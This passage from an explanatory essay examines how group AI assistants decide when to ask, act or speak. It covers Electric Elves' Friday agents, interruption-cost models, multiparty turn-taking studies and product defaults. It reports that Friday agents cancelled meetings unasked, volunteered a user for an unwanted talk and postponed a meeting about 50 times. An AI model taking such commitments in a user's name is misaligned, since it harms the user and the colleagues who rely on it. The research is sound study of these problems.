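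*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark of teamwork, counts some silences as mistakes, including cases in which an AI agent never named a problem, such as a teammate quietly needing help. But naming that problem in front of the group would reveal what the teammate had kept quiet. A private question lets the teammate accept help without an audience if the assistant is right, and involves nobody else if it is wrong.

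Even an assistant that never speaks can affect a group if the members know it is reading. Several of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees felt watched, and one felt a need to be "super positive all the time" in case Team Agent complained. Some moved sensitive subjects such as hiring to chats without it. Another interviewee thought the team might be using its chat less, though the researchers did not measure this. If people move their conversations elsewhere, the assistant loses evidence about what they want, and colleagues who remain in the old chat miss those messages.

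## Deciding for one person while others wait

Some decisions hold up a whole group until one person makes them. Suppose eight people are in a meeting room waiting for a ninth. The ninth person's assistant could tell the others to start, postpone the meeting, or ask its user what to do. When only the user is affected, asking is the cautious choice because an unanswered question changes little. Here, the other eight keep waiting until the user answers. Horvitz's rule does not include this wait cost, which is the loss to a group while a decision it depends on is unmade.

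### Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when they built a team of software agents to take over some of the everyday tasks that kept their own group running (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002, *Electric Elves*). Each researcher had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which dealt with the other researchers' Fridays. It could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for a talk, order lunch and post its user's location on a web page. It contacted people through a dialog box on their workstation, a mobile phone or a handheld organizer, which could carry a GPS receiver.

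Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually predict this better than Friday, but constant questions would have been a nuisance. LookOut had a similar problem, but in Friday's case the other people at the meeting needed the answer too.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version of Friday learned from its user. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked the user what to do. It used the answers to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a recommended action. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and used those replies to build a second tree that determined when to ask.

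Early tests were promising, but when the second tree called for a question, Friday waited indefinitely for the answer. When no answer came, colleagues turned up at the meeting room and wasted their time. The researchers then had Friday follow the first tree if the user did not reply within five minutes. This helped, but the system made four serious mistakes once it was running around the clock.

### Four failures

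All four came from learned rules rather than an expected-utility calculation, so they do not refute Horvitz's rule. But they show some of what the single-user version leaves out.

Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled his meeting with the director of his division because it had generalized too far from a few examples. Its decision tree did not account for how much harm a wrong cancellation would do. Horvitz's rule includes the harm of a mistake, but only to the user, so it would leave out the harm to the director, who also lost the meeting.

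Pynadath's agent, Friday, cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when he didn't answer its question within five minutes. Horvitz's two utilities for asking both assume that the user answers, so they don't cover this case. Friday had asked because it wasn't fit to decide, but after the time limit it had to decide anyway, with little new information. LookOut's character apologized and disappeared if the user didn't answer, which was fine because nobody else was waiting.

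Another Friday agent postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times, for a total of about four hours. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, and each delay may well have suited its user. Evaluating one delay at a time can't show that a single long delay would be better than 50 short ones. A rule that counts only the user's utility also leaves out the other participants, who had to keep changing their plans.

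In the fourth failure, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. It had again generalized from too few examples, and acted when the time limit expired. The single-user rule does not distinguish help that the user can discard from a promise made to other people in the user's name. Tambe could have deleted an unwanted calendar entry without anyone knowing, but he could not have withdrawn from a talk without disappointing his colleagues.

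The five-minute limit was a poor fit for this kind of question. Users took an average of about five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld, and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. If a person is equally likely to answer at any moment, as Scerri and colleagues assume, the chance of an answer within five minutes is 63% at a workstation, 8% on a handheld, and 0.2% when the question is about giving a talk.

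### Asking, buying time and taking the decision back

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. The agent can give the decision to someone, take it back, or change the group's arrangements to allow more time. For example, it might ask its user, postpone a meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, ask again, and then decide by itself. The sequence ends when whoever has control makes the decision.

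They score each strategy on four things: the expected quality of each party's decision, the probability of a response at each moment, the wait cost, and the cost of rescheduling. For asking the user until time T and then acting, the expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

Here Q is the expected utility of a decision before subtracting the wait cost, W(t) is the wait cost up to time t, and P(t) is the probability density of the user's response time. The first term applies if the user answers by time T. The second applies if the user doesn't, so the group waits until T and still gets the agent's decision.

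Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. The user answers in time with probability 0.6. Waiting costs 2 on average if the user answers and 5 if not. Asking and then acting is worth:

0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (4 − 5) = 4.4

Acting immediately is worth 4, so the agent should ask. Now suppose four people are waiting instead of one, which makes the wait costs four times as high:

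0.6 × (10 − 8) + 0.4 × (4 − 20) = −5.2

The agent should now decide at once, although its decision is no better than before. The user is just as likely to answer, and the answer would be just as good. An increase of one eighth in the loss from waiting would be enough to remove the advantage of asking.

Postponing the meeting can make it worthwhile again to ask the user. Suppose that postponing lowers the group's utility by 2, but nobody has to wait while the user considers the question. Postponing and asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 2 = 5.6, which is better than acting immediately. This works for an informal meeting of colleagues. If a full lecture audience has to come back later and the loss is 8, postponing and asking is worth −0.4, and the agent should decide by itself.

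### When to stop waiting

The agent can decide when to take the decision back much as Achloptas and Horvitz's system decides how long to hold a message, except that here the group bears the loss from delay. Let λ be the chance per minute that a user who has not yet answered will do so. The agent should keep waiting as long as the group loses less from another minute's delay than λ × (Q_user − Q_agent), the expected gain from waiting that minute.

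In the example, the user's decision is worth 6 more than the agent's. At a workstation, where people answer after five minutes on average, λ is 0.2, so waiting another minute gains 1.2. If each person in the meeting room loses 0.3 per minute, the agent should wait for an answer when three people are there (a loss of 0.9), but not when five are (a loss of 1.5). If the user has only a handheld, λ is 1/60 and waiting another minute gains only 0.1, so the agent should not keep even one person waiting.

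As with held messages, if the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate, the assistant should either wait indefinitely or decide at once. Taking the decision back from the user later makes sense only if something changes, such as more people arriving in the room or the user becoming harder to reach.

Waiting usually does little harm before the meeting starts, so the agent should normally ask early and take the decision back as people begin to gather. But Scerri and colleagues note that people judge better whether they will be on time when the meeting is closer, so if it is still hours away, the agent may do better to wait before asking.

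They used rough estimates of response times, costs and decision quality to compare the expected utilities of several strategies for Electric Elves.

| Situation | Decide now | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
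| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

(The user is an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones.)

The enormous losses for waiting indefinitely come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their size is not meaningful. The ranking is more informative. Asking first is worth more than twice as much as deciding immediately in three of the four situations. It is worth no more than deciding immediately in the fourth, where the user is hard to reach and many people are waiting.

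Postponing barely matters in this table, but the best number of postponements depends on the problem. The researchers prove that any number can be the best, given some combination of wait costs, response times and decision quality. Postponing is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because the extra time produces nothing if the chance is very low, and the user will probably answer soon anyway if it is very high.

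To test whether such sequences were useful outside their own office, Scerri and colleagues also generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy handed over the decision more than once. When wait costs grew very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When they grew quickly, the agent gave that party a brief chance to decide and then acted itself. Longer sequences were mostly useful when wait costs grew at rates between these two extremes.

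### Seven months of use

The working system had to adjust its plan as people moved around, so the researchers used a Markov decision process, a standard model that describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For each state, an algorithm then finds the action with the highest expected total utility, including utility from later steps. The model of a single meeting had about 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had answered.

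Ten people used this version heavily from June to December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. It often acted several times on the same meeting. The group exchanged very few emails about delays because the agents announced them.

None of the four serious mistakes recurred. The remaining errors were typically as small as asking a user a few minutes too early. Scerri and colleagues say planning ended the repeated delays, because one long postponement has a higher expected utility than many short ones. But they also effectively prohibited a fourth postponement of any meeting. That limit alone would have prevented a repeat of the 50 delays, so the improvement is weak evidence for the rest of the model.

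The researchers were among the users of their own system and did not compare it with a period without agents, so it is unclear how many of the delays were useful. An agent that makes postponing easy might lead a group to postpone more often, with each small delay justified by its own calculation. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. This may have saved their colleagues time, but those users were changing their habits to suit the agent.

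Users also felt they had less privacy when Friday tracked them and posted their location. Friday used the location to work out whether someone would be late, but colleagues could also see where that person was for the rest of the day. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later listed privacy, social norms and the problem of when an agent should decide alone among the project's main lessons.

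The Fridays also chose presenters for research meetings by holding an auction in which each agent could bid on its user's behalf. The agent running the auction had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Waiting longer might bring a better speaker but left the winner less time to prepare. It chose the speaker in five of seven auctions, and the human leader chose in the other two, which involved unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor. Scerri and colleagues wanted the leader to be able to step in because a series of individually reasonable choices could give the same person the job week after week.

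This decision needed no elaborate planning, because the penalty for waiting and the pattern of bids were much the same each time. The researchers replaced the model with three lines of code that gave the leader time to choose and then let the agent decide. When they replayed three past auctions, the simple version closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the full model. The original five-minute limit had the same simple form, but it failed because the researchers had applied it to decisions that differed widely in urgency and in how long people took to answer.

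### Why the agent asks most at middling costs

Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for changing the group's plans and counted the states in which the agent's best action was to ask. The count rose and then fell as the penalty increased, so the agent was least autonomous when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate.

In a simplified example, the user has a 50% chance of being late to a meeting. If the meeting isn't postponed and the user is late, the group loses 10. Postponing carries a fixed loss whether or not the user is late. Asking the user carries a loss of 1, including the wait for an answer. After asking, the agent postpones only if the user expects to be late.

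| Cost of postponing | Expected loss: postpone without asking | Expected loss: keep the time without asking | Expected loss: ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 5.5 |

When the loss from postponing the meeting is small, the agent should postpone without asking, since an unnecessary delay hardly matters. When the loss is very large, the agent should keep the original time, because even a late user would barely justify moving the meeting. In both cases, the benefit of an answer is smaller than the burden of asking. Asking is best when the loss is between 2 and 8, because the answer then makes enough difference to what the agent should do.

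The same rise and fall appeared when the researchers varied the value of the other participants' time, though for a slightly different reason. If their time is worth little, the agent can decide alone because its mistakes do little harm. If their time is very valuable, the agent can't risk waiting for a slow reply and has to decide alone, even if it isn't confident that it is right.

Varying the penalty for rescheduling had a modest effect, with the number of states in which the agent asked staying between roughly 48 and 68. The experiment counted every state once, however rarely a real meeting would reach it, so it doesn't show how many more questions users would receive. The expected response time had a larger effect. As it grew, the number of states in which the agent asked dropped sharply over a narrow range of response times, and eventually the agent stopped asking.

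The office's settings were in a range where small changes had little effect on the agent's behavior. Outside that range, small changes could alter its behavior considerably, particularly changes in how much the meeting was worth without the user. Designers who apply the method in another workplace would therefore need to check how sensitive the agent's behavior is to their own estimates.

### Limits that users set

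People often know things about themselves that are hard to express as a probability or a utility. Electric Elves let users express this knowledge as constraints. A user could forbid Friday to take a certain action in certain circumstances, or require it to. Some users forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime. Others could require it to ask them whenever they were in their office at meeting time, because they knew they would always respond.

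Friday put these constraints ahead of expected utility. It first avoided anything forbidden, then met as many requirements as it could, and only then chose the best remaining option. It also treated an action as forbidden if that action might lead to a situation in which the constraints allowed no action at all.

The researchers combined the constraints of all users, for a total of ten. These excluded 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the meeting model and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. They also made the calculation 28% faster, and 53% faster in the largest version tested, but still left a great many strategies open. No single user had been willing or able to supply ten constraints, so the agent still had to make most of the choices itself.

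The weakness is that one person sets the constraint and others may bear the loss. Like a veto, the constraint favors whoever benefits from the default. Suppose a user tells Friday never to decide about attendance without asking first. In the earlier example with four people waiting, this lowers the expected utility from 4 to −5.2, and most of that loss falls on the people in the meeting room. If the user also forbids Friday to take the decision back, an unanswered question can keep them there indefinitely, which is the problem the researchers started with.

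It seems reasonable to let people forbid an agent from making commitments in their name. If Tambe had told Friday never to volunteer him without his consent, somebody else would have given the talk and little would have been lost. It is harder to defend letting people keep others waiting. One compromise would be to let users insist that the agent ask them first, but let the group set a deadline after which it may postpone the meeting or start without them.

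### Choosing whom to ask

Each Friday agent planned each decision as if it were the only one. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic because someone who receives many requests is less likely to answer any of them promptly. They also point out that if one agent is about to postpone a meeting, the others don't need to ask their users about it. An agent that can ask several people has to consider the demands already made on each of them.

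Fleming and Cohen's model of whether to question a user was the starting point for a series of models that do this. As Jung explains, Fleming added up a person's past interruptions, giving more weight to recent ones and difficult ones. Cheng then combined this idea with the planned sequences from Electric Elves. In Cheng's version, the interruption cost, or bother, of asking a person is:

bother = (unwillingness × attention × difficulty) + (bother so far)ᵏ

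The suggested difficulty values are 5 for an easy question, 10 for a medium one and 20 for a hard one. Unwillingness is 0.5 for a willing person, 1 for a neutral one and 2 for an unwilling one. Attention ranges from 0.75 for someone relaxed to 1.25 for someone busy. Bother so far is the total difficulty of earlier requests, where each request loses 10% of its weight per unit of time. The exponent k is 0.75 for willing people, 1 for neutral people and 1.25 for unwilling ones, so repeated questions annoy unwilling people at an increasing rate.

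Here is the bother of a medium question for someone with no earlier requests and for someone who was asked a medium question one, two and three time units ago.

| Person | No earlier requests | Three recent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Willing and relaxed | 3.8 | 14.7 |
| Neutral | 10.0 | 34.4 |
| Unwilling and busy | 25.0 | 79.2 |

With these values, a person's character affects the bother of a first question more than the moment does. The bother is four times as high for an unwilling person as for a willing one, but only two thirds higher when a person is busy than when they are relaxed. The values are proposed rather than measured, and the earlier studies of interruption suggest that the moment may deserve more weight.

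The agent then chooses the sequence of requests with the highest expected utility, after subtracting the wait cost and the bother.

In Jung's example of such a sequence, a presenter, Ed, has to cancel a group meeting, and an agent must find a new time. The agent can ask Bob, a team leader, and wait five units of time, then ask Ed and wait ten more, and finally choose a time itself. The following numbers are invented to show how accumulated bother can change the plan. Bob's decision is worth 12, Ed's 8 and the agent's 4. Bob answers with probability 0.5 and Ed with probability 0.8. Waiting after each request subtracts 1 from the plan's value if the person answers and 2 if not, and bothering Ed subtracts another 0.5.

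| Strategy | Bothering Bob costs 0.5 | Bothering Bob costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Bob, then agent | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Ed, then agent | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Bob, then Ed, then agent | 6.75 | 4.25 |
| Ed, then Bob, then agent | 5.9 | 5.4 |

At the start of the day, the agent should ask Bob first and Ed second. After Bob has handled a series of other requests, it should ask only Ed, even though Bob would still make the better decision and is no less likely to reply. If Bob also became less likely to reply, the agent would have more reason not to ask him.

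Cheng's model also lets the agent ask for information without giving up the decision. It could ask Bob whether an early date matters more than the presenter's convenience. The answer is valuable partly because it determines who should decide. If Bob prefers an early date, the agent can choose one itself, but if he thinks convenience matters more, it should let Ed choose. If Bob doesn't know or doesn't reply, the agent makes the best choice it can.

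In a hospital emergency room, looking for the person with the most expertise can create a bottleneck, because every agent will request the same specialist. *Reasoning about Interaction for Hospital Decision Making* (Jung, 2010) therefore extends Cheng's model to include the urgency of the case and each person's lack of expertise in the task. The system asks only one question, "Can you take over the decision making?" The person can say yes, say no or fail to respond.

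Letting users decline a question is useful because a quick refusal lets the assistant move on without waiting. In the first worked example, asking was worth 4.4 when 40% of users failed to answer. If that 40% declined immediately instead, the assistant could decide without delay, and asking would be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. An assistant in a busy group should therefore make declining a question at least as easy as answering it.

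If someone refuses, or no one in the sequence responds, Jung's system updates its estimates and makes a new plan. This suits an emergency room, where a doctor who was free five minutes ago may now be with a patient. But the calculation assigns replanning a utility of zero, as if nothing useful could follow, so it may undervalue a short round of requests that leaves time for another. Cohen and colleagues report that the approach did well in simulations of patient care, though simulations can't show whether the bother formula matches how real doctors feel about being asked.

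The formula could also be unfair to helpful people. Willing people are less bothered by each question, and Jung's model also assigns them a higher probability of responding. With the values above, a willing, relaxed person who has just handled three requests still has a lower bother score (14.7) than an unwilling, busy colleague who has handled none (25). If the two are equally capable, the agent will send the first person a fourth request. A colleague who ignores early questions may soon receive very few.

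## When to take a turn in a group conversation

The Friday agents could wait minutes or hours for a reply, but an assistant in a spoken conversation has a second or two to decide whether to speak. When several people are present, it can't assume that a pause means it is its turn to speak. *Decisions about Turns in Multiparty Conversation* (Bohus and Horvitz, 2011) applies expected utility to this decision by assigning a cost to each outcome and choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

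### Who has the floor

The floor is the accepted right to speak at a given moment. In the model from Bohus and Horvitz's *Computational Models for Multiparty Turn-Taking*, the person who has the floor either holds it or releases it, to particular people or to anyone who wants it. Everyone else either tries to take the floor or makes no claim to it. The floor passes to a new speaker only when one person releases it and another takes it.

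When a system talks with one person, its turn normally starts when that person's ends, so it mainly has to detect when the person has finished. In a group, it also has to work out whose turn is next. Suppose a quiz machine asks Ann and Bob a question, and Ann turns to Bob, says she has no idea, and asks if he knows. Ann has finished speaking, but she has given the next turn to Bob. If the machine speaks during the silence that follows, it interrupts them.

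An attempt to take the floor can end in three ways:

- **The system gets the floor.** Nobody else starts speaking until at least 0.3 seconds after the system does.
- **Someone else gets the floor.** The system hears them before it has started, and drops its plan.
- **Both start at once.** The other person starts too late for the system to notice in time, or within 0.3 seconds after the system starts. Bohus and Horvitz call this a floor battle.

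Floor battles are hard to avoid because systems detect speech with a delay. One system took about 0.7 seconds to detect speech and a further 0.15 seconds to start talking once it had decided to, so it could talk over someone who had already been speaking for half a second.

### The trivia game

The data came from a trivia game that Bohus and Horvitz describe in detail in *Multiparty Turn Taking in Situated Dialog*. An animated head on a screen asked the questions, and the players could discuss each one before answering. Sixty people came in groups of four, and every possible pair and trio within each group played one game. This produced 150 games, 90 with two players and 60 with three.

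The system inferred whom a speaker was addressing mainly from the direction the speaker was facing. It also treated a remark as addressed to another player if it couldn't interpret the remark or if the remark lasted more than three seconds. When it classified a remark as addressed to itself, it usually replied at once. Otherwise it waited, in most cases for 3.5 seconds, and spoke if nobody else had.

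The system misjudged whether the speaker was addressing it in 18% of 3,265 cases. In 305 of them it treated a remark between players as addressed to it, and in 277 it missed a remark that was addressed to it.

To find out how much these errors mattered, the researchers had nine Microsoft employees each watch videos of three games from a set of nine. The raters pressed a button whenever they thought the system had made a turn-taking error, then went back and scored each error from 0 (no error) to 5 (worst error). The table shows the average scores.

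| What the system did | Speaker was addressing the system | Speaker was addressing someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke at once, no clash | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Spoke at once and clashed | 0.25 | 1.76 |
| Waited, and someone else spoke | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Waited, then spoke, no clash | 2.58 | 0.00 |
| Waited, then spoke and clashed | 1.83 | 0.55 |

The raters objected most to a long silence after someone had spoken to the system, more than to any interruption. That finding seems to rest on few cases, because the raters also, oddly, judged a late reply less bad when there was a clash. Still, an assistant that keeps quiet whenever it is unsure would do badly by these ratings.

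The system clashed with players even when it correctly judged that the speaker had given it the floor. This happened 182 times (including 17 false clashes in which the system detected its own voice), compared with 101 clashes after it wrongly judged that it had been given the floor. In the correct cases, players may have taken its slow response as a sign that it had nothing to say, or another player may have wanted to add an answer.

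Sometimes, instead of speaking, the system turned its head to another player and raised its eyebrows to give that player the turn. The raters never penalized this when the speaker had been addressing someone else, but gave it an average penalty of 0.42 when the speaker had been addressing the system. Like the mark on LookOut's icon, a small gesture does little harm if the system has guessed wrong.

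### Choosing the moment to speak

Under the original rules, the system could speak only immediately or after 3.5 seconds. With the expected-utility method, it evaluates every tenth of a second in between.

1. When a speaker stops, the system estimates the probability that they have released the floor to it. It uses the sound of the voice, the direction it came from, which way people are facing and the state of the game.
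2. It lists its possible plans, which are to speak now, to speak in 0.1 seconds if nobody else has started, to speak in 0.2 seconds, and so on.
3. For each plan, it estimates the probabilities of the three outcomes. These depend on how soon people usually speak again and on the system's own delays.
4. It works out each plan's expected cost.
5. If the plan with the lowest expected cost is to speak now, it speaks. If not, it waits a tenth of a second and repeats the calculation, taking into account that it still hasn't heard anyone.

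In symbols, the system picks the time t that minimizes

Σ P(o | E, t) × C(o)

where o is one of the three outcomes, with its timing, E is the evidence so far and C(o) is the cost. Two limits apply whatever the costs are. The system never starts while it can hear someone speaking, and it always speaks after 3.5 seconds of silence.

Bohus and Horvitz fitted curves to the raters' scores to get a penalty for speaking at each moment. If the speaker was addressing the system, the penalty rises the longer the system waits. If the speaker was addressing someone else, the penalty starts high but falls towards zero as the silence continues, since few people mind if the system moves the conversation along after a long pause.

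The following example shows how the two curves combine, using invented numbers and only three possible moments to speak. Each loss already averages over the chance that someone else speaks first.

| Plan | Cost if the speaker was addressing the system | Cost if not | Expected cost at 90% | At 60% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak now | 0.1 | 1.0 | **0.19** | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Speak after 1 second | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | **0.38** | 0.26 |
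| Speak after 2 seconds | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.56 | **0.22** |

(The percentages are the probability that the speaker was addressing the system. Bold marks the best plan.)

A system that is nearly sure should answer at once, and one that is doubtful should wait a while. The original rules treated 60% and 90% confidence alike.

One case from the games shows the effect a short wait can have. A player paused for 0.4 seconds and then resumed speaking, but the system detected the pause only 0.3 seconds after the player had resumed. Under the original rules, the system treated the floor as released to it and started to speak, causing a clash with an estimated cost of 1.78.

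The new method estimated the probability of a floor release at only 0.6 and calculated that the best plan was to wait 1.2 seconds before speaking. It gave the same answer a tenth of a second later. After 0.6 seconds, the system would have heard the player and dropped its plan, for an estimated loss of 0.04.

In a second case, a player did release the floor to the system, but the original rules did not detect this and set a wait of 3.5 seconds. Another player broke the silence after 2.2 seconds, at an estimated cost of 1.09. The new method estimated a 76% chance of a release and would have had the system speak after 1.5 seconds, at a cost of 0.22.

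At first, the calculation put the best moment to speak 0.8 seconds away. When 0.8 seconds had passed, it moved the best moment to 1.1 seconds, and kept moving it later until it reached 1.5. A consistent calculation would not do this, because the original plan to speak at 0.8 seconds already assumed that nobody would have spoken by then.

The system probably kept postponing its reply because it estimated whether it had the floor only once, when the speaker stopped. If players who are talking to each other usually carry on within a second, a longer silence is evidence that they are waiting for the system. A system that updated its estimate during the silence would have replied sooner, and Bohus and Horvitz planned to add such updates.

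### What the replay can show

Bohus and Horvitz trained the new method on 76 games and replayed decisions from 67 others to estimate what it would have done. They did not run it with live players.

| Method | Mean cost |
|---|---|
| Original guess about the floor, original rules | 0.43 |
| Learned guess about the floor, original rules | 0.29 |
| Learned guess about the floor, expected utility | 0.21 |

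Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from better guesses about whether the speaker had released the floor to the system. On remarks that didn't overlap with the system's own speech, the learned model was wrong 13% of the time, compared with 20% for the original model. Choosing actions by expected utility then reduced the remaining cost by a little over a quarter.

These figures cover only a third of the study's data. If a player spoke after 2.2 seconds in the real game, the researchers can work out what would have happened had the system waited longer. But if the system spoke first without a clash, they can't know who would have spoken had it waited, so they left out all such turns. Most of these were prompt replies to someone who had spoken to the system, with a penalty of zero. A more cautious method would have delayed some of them, so the true gain is probably smaller than the table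 shows.

Reporting the costs to two decimal places also overstates their certainty. The original system nearly always spoke either at once or after about 3.5 seconds, so the raters had almost no examples in between. The new method often places turns in that gap, where its costs come from the assumed shape of the curve, and the evaluation uses the same curves to score the method.

The raters were outsiders watching videos, and nobody asked the players how a particular clash had affected them. In a survey after the games, the players rated how often the system made each mistake overall, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), so their answers can't be matched to individual decisions. The average was 3.2 for interrupting at the wrong time and 3.0 for waiting too long, so the players saw the two faults as about equally common.

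Assigning a single loss to each outcome also hides who bears it. A shy player who gives up after the system talks over them loses more than a player who was about to win the argument anyway. This difference mattered little in the game, because the players shared a goal and the system was their host. Bohus and Horvitz warn that speaking out of turn may do more harm in other settings, where people don't expect the machine to keep the conversation moving.

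The largest gap is that the system never has to decide whether a remark is worth making, as an assistant in a meeting must. The system always has something to say, such as the next question, and the 3.5-second limit ensures that it eventually speaks. The remark's value therefore cancels out when the system compares speaking now with waiting, as it does for a message held for a busy person.

This would require adding the value of the remark and an option never to speak to the model. Suppose the system is certain nobody was addressing it, and the invented costs above apply. A remark worth 0.02 isn't worth making even after two seconds, when speaking costs 0.05. If a warning is worth 3 now, 1.5 in one second and nothing after that, the system should give it immediately, because its net value is 2 now and 1.3 after a second. The value of a remark therefore affects both whether and when the system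 should speak.

The method also doesn't cover when to stop talking. During the games, players talked over the system more than 1,000 times while it kept speaking, mostly when it was explaining why an answer was wrong. Some of this was laughter or murmured agreement. In other cases the system "blindly continues", as Bohus and Horvitz put it, while the players discuss the explanation.

### Speaking by label

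In a text chat, nobody has to wait for a turn, because two people can type at the same time. The assistant mainly has to decide whether a message is worth posting at that point in the discussion. Two systems from 2026 make this decision without assigning a penalty to either speaking or staying silent.

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to look for eight kinds of trouble in a group discussion, such as a forgotten constraint or an argument that goes in circles. The model posts a short message if it finds a problem that the group isn't already sorting out. Its instructions describe in words when to speak and contain no probabilities or costs.

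The test used 3,244 moments from software discussions, meetings and synthetic chats. Language models labelled half of the moments "intervene" and half "silence", and two doctoral students checked the doubtful cases. At the moments labelled "silence", an ordinary chat assistant running on GPT-5.4 spoke every time, while ProACT on the same model spoke 39.3% of the time. A smaller model judged the ordinary assistant's behavior appropriate at 65.2% of these moments and ProACT's at 89.6%. By the smaller model's assessment, ProACT stayed silent when it should have spoken at 4.7% of the moments labelled "intervene".

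The comparison was easy to win because the ordinary assistant's only task was to write the next message. The judge also often disagreed with the labels. It accepted 83.5% of ProACT's silences at moments labelled "intervene", so if the bad silences make up 4.7% of those moments, ProACT must have been silent at about 28% of them. Across both halves of the test, ProACT's choices matched the labels only about 66% of the time, when a coin toss would match 50%. Yang and colleagues call the labels a reference, not the truth, which is fair because people disagree about when to speak. But the evidence that ProACT times its messages well then depends on another model's opinion.

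The test also differs from most chats because its two labels are evenly split. If only one message in twenty called for help, ProACT would, at the rates above, post about 41 times per 100 messages, and fewer than four of those posts would come when help was called for. The judge might approve most of the other posts individually, but the test did not have it assess them together.

GroupGPT, described earlier for its privacy filter, decides when to speak using a small model that Shen and colleagues trained on segments of real group chats. Each segment was labelled to show whether the assistant should speak and why. On 500 test segments, the version they chose correctly decided whether to speak 83.4% of the time, close to the 86.4% achieved by three people who agreed on each answer together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted but not trained for the task, reached 73.7%.

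GPT-4o scored only 58.0%, slightly worse than random guessing, although when it spoke, it identified the reason for speaking almost as well as people did. Shen and colleagues attribute the low score to the caution of large models. Whether caution is a fault depends on how much harm a needless message does, but the researchers had already settled that question by deliberately making the labels favor speaking, to reduce the risk of missing a useful moment. Their published scores imply that speaking was the right answer in about two thirds of the test segments, so an assistant that always spoke would have beaten GPT-4o.

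Labels like these reflect an implicit trade-off between interrupting people and failing to help them. A designer who moves GroupGPT from a chat between five friends to a channel with 500 members would have to label the data again to account for the extra people each message interrupts. A simple remedy would be to have the small model estimate the probability that a message would help, and to send the message only if that probability exceeds a threshold based on the group's size and purpose.

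People who used GroupGPT liked its timing, rating it 4.38 out of 5 on average. When a large model decided when to speak instead of the small one, the average fell to 3.11. Each version took part in a different group's discussion, so some of the gap may reflect the groups, but removing other parts of the system changed timing scores much less. The result supports training a model specifically to decide when to speak, and costs can still be added afterwards.

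### What products do by default

Many commercial group assistants avoid having to decide when to speak by responding only when someone mentions them. Microsoft tells users of Channel Agent, its project assistant for Teams, to type its name to reach it. Gulf News' *WhatsApp* reports that Meta says its assistant sees and answers only the messages that tag it, and Factly found a similar rule in WhatsApp's help pages.

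A mention leaves no doubt that the assistant may speak, so waiting for one by default removes the guess that the trivia system got wrong 18% of the time. Users can also predict what the assistant will do, as Shneiderman wanted. The drawback is that the assistant can never point out a problem that nobody has noticed.

According to Gumloop's *Why Does My Agent Respond to Every Message in a Slack Thread*, the company's assistant can by default answer every message in a thread, but once a third person joins, it answers only when mentioned. This rule is a crude way to account for bystanders, but it is easy to understand.

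OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would follow a group's conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. A reviewer for Make Tech Easier found that it stayed quiet while friends exchanged greetings but sometimes jumped in unasked, and recommended the setting that made it wait for a mention. OpenAI began closing the feature in July 2026. *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives simplicity as the reason and doesn't mention the timing of ChatGPT's replies.

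When a company builds an agent with ChatGPT and adds it to Slack, the person who sets it up chooses when it replies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* lists two settings, "Respond to all relevant messages" and "Only reply when @mentioned". Since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, an agent can also keep answering relevant messages in a thread after one mention. This suits threads where the first mention shows that people want the agent there.

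By default, Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, decides for itself when to speak. It reads the messages in a channel and can reply to any of them, though Anthropic says it usually does nothing. It may give a short answer it already has or offer to take on a task. It can make the offer to the whole thread or on a card that only one person sees, which avoids interrupting the others. If that person accepts, however, the assistant tells the thread and quotes the offer.

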